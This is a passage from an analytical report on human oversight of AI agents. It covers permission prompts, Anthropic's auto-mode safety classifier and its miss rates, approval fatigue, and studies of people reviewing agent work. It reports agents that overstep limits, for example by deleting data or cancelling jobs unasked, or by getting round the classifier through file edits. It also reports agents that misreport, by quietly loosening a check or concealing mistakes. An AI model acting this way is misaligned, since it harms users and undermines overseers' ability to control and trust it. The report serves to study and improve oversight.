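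h − p = (1 − p) × (1 − q).

If the agent is right 90% of the time and conceals nothing, asking such a user is worthwhile when a mistake would do more than ten times as much harm as the question. If it conceals half of its mistakes, a mistake would have to do more than twenty times as much harm. If it conceals all of them, asking is never worthwhile.

Designers can reduce q by having an ordinary program fill in part of the message from the logs: the number of rows that failed, every change to the format check, and the exact script that will run. The loosened check would then appear in the message even if the agent considered it unimportant. The program could also show some of the 800 codes next to the originals, so the user can look at the data as a doctor looks at the patient.

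An accurate message can also go out of date. In research that Gómez Lund and colleagues cite, half of the handover documents were inaccurate or obsolete within six hours of a night shift, mainly because patients' medication had changed, and only 40% were still current by morning. If the shop's agent sends its message at noon and keeps working on the order records, the figures may be out of date when the user opens the message at six. The program should therefore update the figures when the user opens the message, and check them again before the script runs.

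## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents usually give people much less to read than the handover message for the shop's user, which takes about a minute. A permission prompt shows one proposed action, often a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), and the developer approves or refuses it before it runs. Until 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before writing any file or running any shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

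### What developers do with the prompts

Many commands don't reveal their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 user reports, gives the example "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but a developer who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the reports, prompts gave users too little information to decide. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and some had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

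In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

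Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions much more carefully than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code later can't make up for this, because a deleted table or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

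Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

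### The check that replaced most prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

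Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an early version sorted the agent's actions:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed through a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the developer can normally undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
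3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that quickly decides whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If this first decision is to block, the model looks at the same information again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. This avoids a weakness of the handover message, whose reader depends partly on the agent's account. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell without the command results whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

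More than twenty rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it elsewhere, weakening security, trusting code or services without good reason, and bypassing reviews or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes hard blocks, which apply whatever the user asks for, from soft blocks, which the user can lift by asking for the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite the code's shared history if the user asks for exactly that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". By this standard, the shop user's request to move the customer records doesn't authorise the agent to delete the "region_code" column.

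When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without an interface for asking, it stops.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier might be a step back for someone who carefully checks every action, and called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful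 human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### One dangerous command

Most people do not check every action carefully, and Anthropic tried to measure how much they miss. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

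| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, or 943 commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. They caught six, which suggests that some commands were hard for both.

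The testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic's article doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. Testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the decline could come from which testers were still answering prompts by then. Fatigue from a long session also can't explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands early on.

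### How much the study shows

The testers had little reason to protect the code. It wasn't theirs, they wouldn't have had to spend a weekend restoring a deleted database, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer working on their own company's systems would probably do better, but even one who caught four times as many commands as the testers would catch only 54%.

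Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The study used clearly dangerous commands, which are presumably among the easiest for an automated check to recognise, although people should find them easy too. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) readily accepts that people stop reading prompts. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

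People were much more attentive in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action refused 142 of 238 overreaching actions, or about 60%. Automated review by a model blocked about 54% of them.

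These participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts, which described each action's effects in everyday terms, and more than a third of the actions were ones to refuse. A developer may see hundreds of technical commands before a dangerous one. The 13.6% figure is therefore best read as applying to long series of mostly harmless technical prompts, and people can do much better when prompts are few and clear.

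Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. The agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

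However, users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Such a session can do more damage than an ordinary one, however it is supervised.

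The percentages also don't account for how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automatic ones, making manual approval slightly safer. The true flagging rates may be very different, but without them nobody can tell which mode led to harm more often.

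### The 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

The check does far worse when an action's safety depends on what the user meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called AmPermBench and ran it on the version of auto mode available in April 2026. The test has 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many are vague about which ones. For example, a request such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" comes with several similar jobs, some belonging to other people or other tickets. Fixed rules determine which ones the agent may act on.

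The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 actions the classifier examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allowed without examining them. In this test, some of those files controlled jobs and stored data. The classifier might block a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job from "jobs.json". Ji and colleagues think the agent edited files because it couldn't find the usual command, not because it was trying to evade the check.

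Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The tasks were synthetic, and a language model judged most of the actions, though a person who rechecked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. The 81% is therefore the failure rate of an early version on unusually hard cases, not of the current check in normal use.

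The experiment also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would do better. They might, because the user who asked for "my stale job" usually knows which job they meant. If a prompt names the job and its owner, the user may see the mistake at a glance. Such a prompt is similar to the clarifying question in the first section, which the user can answer without having followed the work. The classifier has to infer the user's intention from a few messages, so prompting the user would often work better.

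### Why users reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one prompt in 100 concerned a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99%.

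Plans should be easier for people to judge than prompts. They are rarer and describe the whole approach, so the user can compare it with the goal. They also usually arrive soon after the user has described the task, before the user has turned to other work. In the shop, a plan that ended with "delete the old columns once the data are copied" might well have reminded the user of the accounts department's report, which the prompt to run the deletion failed to do two hours later.

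But users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one, such as one that changes fewer files. Claude Code has a separate plan mode, and developers who choose it presumably want to discuss the approach. The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. When developers interrupted an agent, 65% said it was because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

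Preference probably explains most rejected prompts too. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, they refuse a dangerous action in 0.136% of all prompts, less than a twentieth of the 3% they reject.

People don't seem to automatically examine permission prompts more closely when they get fewer of them. Some participants in Yan's experiment first set rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but let more of the agent's overreach through, mostly by approving it when asked. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer prompts.

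The 39% shows that users pay attention to plans and will reject them, but not that they would catch a dangerous step. The best way to find out would be to plant one in some plans, as Anthropic did with the prompts, and count how many users object. Users also can't learn from a plan about problems that come up later, such as the rows that failed the format check in the shop.

### What a prompt is worth

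A prompt is useful when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the interruption. Let r be the chance that the action is dangerous and s the chance that the person catches it if it is, with c_w and c_a again the costs of a mistake and of asking. Then

value of a prompt = r × s × c_w − c_a.

This is the corrected rule from the first section in another form. Without a prompt, the decision is right with probability 1 − r. With one, it is right with probability 1 − r + r × s, provided that the person never refuses a harmless action. The person's advantage, h − p, is therefore r × s, and the prompt is worthwhile when

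c_w / c_a > 1 / (r × s).

Suppose that 1% of actions are dangerous and an interruption costs ten seconds. The harm then has to exceed the following amounts:

| Catch rate | Harm, in interruptions | Harm, in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 13.6% (testers on average) | 735 | 2 hours |
| 89% (as accurate as the check) | 112 | 19 minutes |

The last row is for a person who is as accurate as the check but has to stop work for each decision. The check rarely interrupts anyone, so it can be worth using even when the possible harm is much smaller.

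Before an action that could destroy a week's work, it is worth asking even a tired developer for approval if at least 1% of such actions are dangerous. The share is probably much lower for routine commands. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the harm needed to justify asking is ten times what it is at 1%, or about 20 hours of lost work at the average catch rate.

Prompts are worth much less when the automated check is already running, because they help only with the dangerous commands that the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught six such commands, or 0.57% of all the dangerous ones. Asking about every action as well would be worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous command outweighed about 17,500 interruptions, which would take 49 hours. Six cases are too few for a precise figure, but they suggest that someone who uses the check gains little by also clicking through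 every prompt.

Like the rule for asking, this formula leaves out how each prompt affects the attention that the next one gets.

### When asking less is safer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect. A guard, a program that scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100, lets low-risk actions run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. If n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C the reviewer's capacity, then

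reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Danger can get through in two ways. If the guard asks about too little, it lets dangerous actions run itself. If it asks about too much, the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous action arrives. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand and looked for the share of questions that let the least danger through:

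| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of them. The exact shares mean little for everyday work, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. When most actions are harmless, the safest share to ask about would presumably be much smaller.

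Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. His simulation involved no people, and he says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's figures support a decline but not this curve. Its testers began at about 17%, far below the perfect reliability of Turan's fresh reviewer. Turan's reviewer also never recovers, though a developer can take a break.

The benefit of asking less depends on the guard knowing which questions to drop. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly, and the reviewer follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 25:

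- If the guard asks about all 100, the reviewer's average reliability is 55.6%, and they catch between five and six of the ten.
- If it asks about the 40 riskiest and these include nine of the dangerous ones, the average reliability is 94%, and the reviewer catches between eight and nine.
- If it asks about 40 at random, the reviewer is just as fresh but sees only four of the dangerous ones on average, and catches fewer than four.

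An agent that asks less often without judging risk well can therefore be less safe than one that asks about everything. Apart from the guard's mistakes, judging risk is difficult because reviewers disagree on what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one.

### Which prompts to keep

The evidence justifies dropping prompts for routine commands where an automated check is available, but not removing the person from every decision. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous.

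Claude Code lets users keep prompts for particular commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, an "ask" rule always triggers a prompt, even in auto mode. A user could write such a rule for every command that sends code to the shared repository. But the rule matches the beginning of the command's text, so it misses the same command written slightly differently. A separate program that inspects the full command can catch these variants. Rules based on a command's effects would be safer still. In the shop, such a rule would have to cover anything that deletes customer data, whether the agent uses a database command or a script.

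Some users also keep control of decisions that affect other people. A platform manager at Garner Health, a customer Vorwerck describes, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages on its own. The classifier can detect whether a message leaks a password, but the manager knows far more about how a colleague will take it.

The remaining prompts should let the user specify what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. If the shop's user refuses a command to delete the column, the agent might reasonably look for another way to finish the migration and remove the column with a script. The user should be able to answer "keep this column, however you do it", and the system should apply that answer to every later action.

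Prompts that follow a series of blocks need the most explanation. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so the user is probably less tired of prompts but has missed more of the work. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, when the agent has repeatedly failed to find an acceptable way forward. The user can't see this from a prompt that shows only the next command. The prompt should list the blocked actions, the reasons they were blocked, and what the agent was trying to achieve, and the agent should change nothing until the user has read them.

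## People checking an agent's work they did not watch

A prompt that lists the actions an agent tried, and why the system blocked them, shows the user some of the history they missed. This helps only if readers notice what went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies for Microsoft Research. In each, twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an interface for a web-browsing agent that shows a written log of its steps, short summaries of groups of steps, and screenshots of the pages it visited.

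### What people missed with the full log

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave each one and come back to it. One of nine attempts to order a pizza ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts failed.

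In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Many participants hardly used the log. Some looked mainly at the final answer, and others opened the log only if the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway. Reading the log didn't always help. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

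The important steps are also hard to find in a full log. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 recorded runs of web agents by hand. An average run had about twelve steps, and only three of them mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand:

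- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- The citation display justified the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants judged finished tasks and could still open the full log.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
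|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a step looks the same whether the agent carried it out well or badly. "Find the youth price" is a sensible step even if the agent then makes the price up. A reader can tell from the flowchart that the agent skipped a step, but they have to think of the missing step themselves.

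With the specification, the reader looks at the task instead. They can compare each requirement with what they asked for and see what the agent failed to find. The assumptions are especially useful because the reader may know better than the agent whether they are true. In the shop from the first section, one assumption would be that no report still uses the old column. The user could recognise this as false without knowing anything about the last two hours of work.

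However, the difference between the flowchart and the specification is only six judgments out of 23. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants spent longer with the specification and opened the full log more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart, so some of its advantage may come from the extra effort. Several participants also found it confusing to read a list of requirements without being told what the agent had done.

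### More confidence, but no more errors found

The third study tested an interface in which clicking a requirement in the specification took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants took a little under four minutes per answer on average.

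| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the original interface. They caught the same number of errors with both interfaces.

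The other two differences are also uncertain. With so few people, the time saved could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

The ticks may explain why people became more confident. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A handover message that the agent writes itself has the same weakness. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

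Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing people the evidence. Their display, HANSEL, presents working copies of the web pages behind the agent's answer, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In a test with 14 people, those who reached the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with only the log and links to the sources. Average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it. But when the agent's answer was wrong, participants corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

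Across the two experiments, people dealt with 32 of 52 wrong answers when using the better displays, compared with 30 of 52 otherwise. The experiments were too small to rule out a useful benefit. A study would need about 370 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65% in the share dealt with, and these had 24 and 28.

The extra confidence could still do harm. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its users accept every right answer and catch 54% of the wrong ones, as in the Microsoft study. Out of 100 answers, they accept 80 right ones and about nine wrong ones. About one in ten of the answers they accept is wrong, and a display that makes them surer of those answers gives them less reason to check them again.

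### Code that looked fine

A coding agent's work comes with automatic tests, which a web search usually lacks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people use them. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests, and in two it failed the tests and came with a comment that pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

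Participants readily noticed the visible failures because they had to pass the tests before moving on. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Their average confidence on these tasks was 4.1 out of 5, and it was almost as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. The correct code had no defects to detect, so it has no comparable rate.

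One program with a hidden defect calculated what gym members owed but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. A participant had to think of entering a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or spot the mistake in the code.

### Feeling attentive, acting attentive and finding the defect

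Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that are easy to confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running the code or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. The study followed each hidden defect from one stage to the next:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
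|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages.

By far the most common failure was to do some checking but not check anything relevant. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. Reviewers did extra checks in 92% of cases, so an employer who recorded only whether they did so might have concluded that oversight was working well. In five cases, people saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

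People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative than their confidence about whether they had fixed a defect. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. They also spent longer on the defects they fixed, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Some of that time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would succeed.

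Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the last three. They didn't check more often, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. The feedback may have helped, although practice could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people checking an agent that usually works well will keep losing the caution they gain from its occasional failures.

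The catch rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and advanced programmers fixed 57%, compared with 17% for beginners. The overall 39% is therefore not a general catch rate. The tasks were also artificial, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the stakes felt low.

*Looks Fine to Me* still describes the shop's problem well, because the agent turned a visible failure into a hidden defect when it loosened the format check. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a study by Wang and Wang in which people could give a coding agent feedback only on its visible output. No task succeeded completely, because different faults in a program can produce the same output, and the reviewers couldn't tell which fault had caused it.

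### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Watching an agent work should give people more context than reading about it afterwards. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with 22 people and 16 imitation websites. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to data sharing. Participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could let it continue or skip ahead to reject its actions.

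Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their detailed figures, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in only ten. They avoided it less often in two, and in the other four everyone in both groups avoided it. Some of the gains were large. With the ticked box, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%, although each figure is based on only about ten people.

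Much of this came from caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't noticed. Stopping had no downside for them in the experiment, but at home they would have had to finish the purchase themselves.

Supervising the agent also narrowed participants' attention to what it was doing. They reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices, which left them less attention for the page. A live view of the shop's migration might also draw the user's attention to the running script and away from the report that depends on the old column.

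In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 of the sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five were also the hardest for people, both supervisors and those working alone. Between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided the manipulation on them, compared with at least 91% on the rest. Operator therefore seems to have asked in the right places, but many people would still have given it the wrong answer.

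### Planning with the agent beforehand

People who can't easily recover the context afterwards could build more of it before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many drafted a plan with the agent, questioned it, and sometimes wrote a key piece of the code themselves. They also split the work into small parts they could test separately. Several did this to have less to review and repair later.

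The users rarely watched the agent work. They found the result hard to review because they hadn't written the code, and one user spent a long time trying to understand it just to change something like a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

Planning helps with this because the developer knows what the code is supposed to do and how its parts should fit together. But a plan doesn't show what happens later. Some developers still judged the agent's work by how good the plan looked, much like the people who accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed logical. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although every hidden defect in *Looks Fine to Me* had passed the supplied tests.

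The interviews can't show whether planning reduces errors. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Planning is probably still worthwhile for catching misunderstandings about the goal, but the user also needs to know where the agent departed from the plan. In the shop, the user would need to know when the agent loosened the format check.

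### The remedies Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents wears away the skills and attention that people need to oversee them. They propose six groups of remedies, some for the developers of agents and others for the organisations that use them. Their paper reports no experiment of its own, and the evidence for the remedies is uneven:

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
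|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording your own view before seeing the agent's; answering a question before approving | Promising in experiments with AI advice |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; automatic checks; better displays | Automatic checks caught most dangerous commands; displays saved time |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times; planting known errors | Planted errors measure the catch rate; little evidence that monitoring raises it |
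| Training and exercises | Doing the task regularly without AI; learning to notice fatigue | Training did not prevent automation bias in older research |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | None of the agent studies described here tested these |
| Role design | Choosing qualified reviewers who gain nothing from approving | None of the agent studies described here tested this directly |

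Support for friction comes largely from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that making people think before they accept an AI system's advice can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such systems. Adding a step is not enough, because coding agents' permission prompts also require explicit approval, and Anthropic's testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. Limits on what the agent may do alone can backfire, as in Yan's experiment, where people who first set such limits let more of the agent's overreach through.

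Planting errors is the most interesting of the monitoring proposals, because missing one is direct evidence that a reviewer has stopped catching mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break or retraining. The closest thing to a test of this is in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people fixed nearly twice as many defects after getting feedback midway through the study. The idea is therefore worth a proper trial with a comparison group that gets no feedback.

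Two of the monitoring proposals are new, and none of the studies above tried them. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. This may not work well, because people can do a lot of checking without checking the right thing. The other is to track whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff.

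### Would better displays solve the problem?

There is a reasonable case for putting most of the effort into displays. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes research in which people relied too heavily on AI when checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth, and less so when explanations made checking easy enough. On this view, people ignored Magentic-UI's log because they had a bad tool, not because they were careless, and a better tool would get them to check.

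The experiments support the first half of this argument. Better displays made checking quicker, which is useful in itself because, under the rule from the first section, a quicker check is worth making for less serious mistakes. HANSEL cut the time for a correct answer by about 22%. If that time is the only downside of asking, and the person's advantage over the agent stays the same, checking becomes worthwhile for mistakes that are about 22% less serious.

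The second half has much weaker support. People who checked faster did not clearly catch more errors, and they became more confident. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools are necessary, but they object that explanations can be wrong, that people may accept them instead of thinking for themselves, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The green ticks in the Microsoft interface illustrate the first two problems. The samples were too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, but there is not yet enough evidence for a company to rely on one.

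Displays seem most likely to help when they make a hidden problem visible. Like the handover message, such a display needs information the agent didn't write, such as independent test results. It also has to show what those tests leave out, because people easily take a pass as proof that everything works. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting the requirements that nobody has tested, though they haven't tried it. For the shop's user, "format check passed" would be worse than no message, because it would hide that the agent had loosened the check.

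## Whether agents know when to ask

Even a good display shows the user only what the agent brings to them. The shop's agent asked before deleting the column but loosened the format check without telling the user, although a mistake there could matter just as much. To ask at the right moments, an agent has to notice when it is about to make a decision it can't make well alone. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well language models do this.

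### The price each model puts on a question

Under the cost rule from the first section, an agent should ask when its chance of being right falls below a threshold that depends on the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models used in practice. They used decisions people had already made: whether guests kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether reviewers considered a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families.

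For each case, the model read a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint and plotted how often the model passed cases to a person at each level. They fitted a straight line to the points and took the accuracy at which the model would pass on half the cases as its implicit threshold.

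| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
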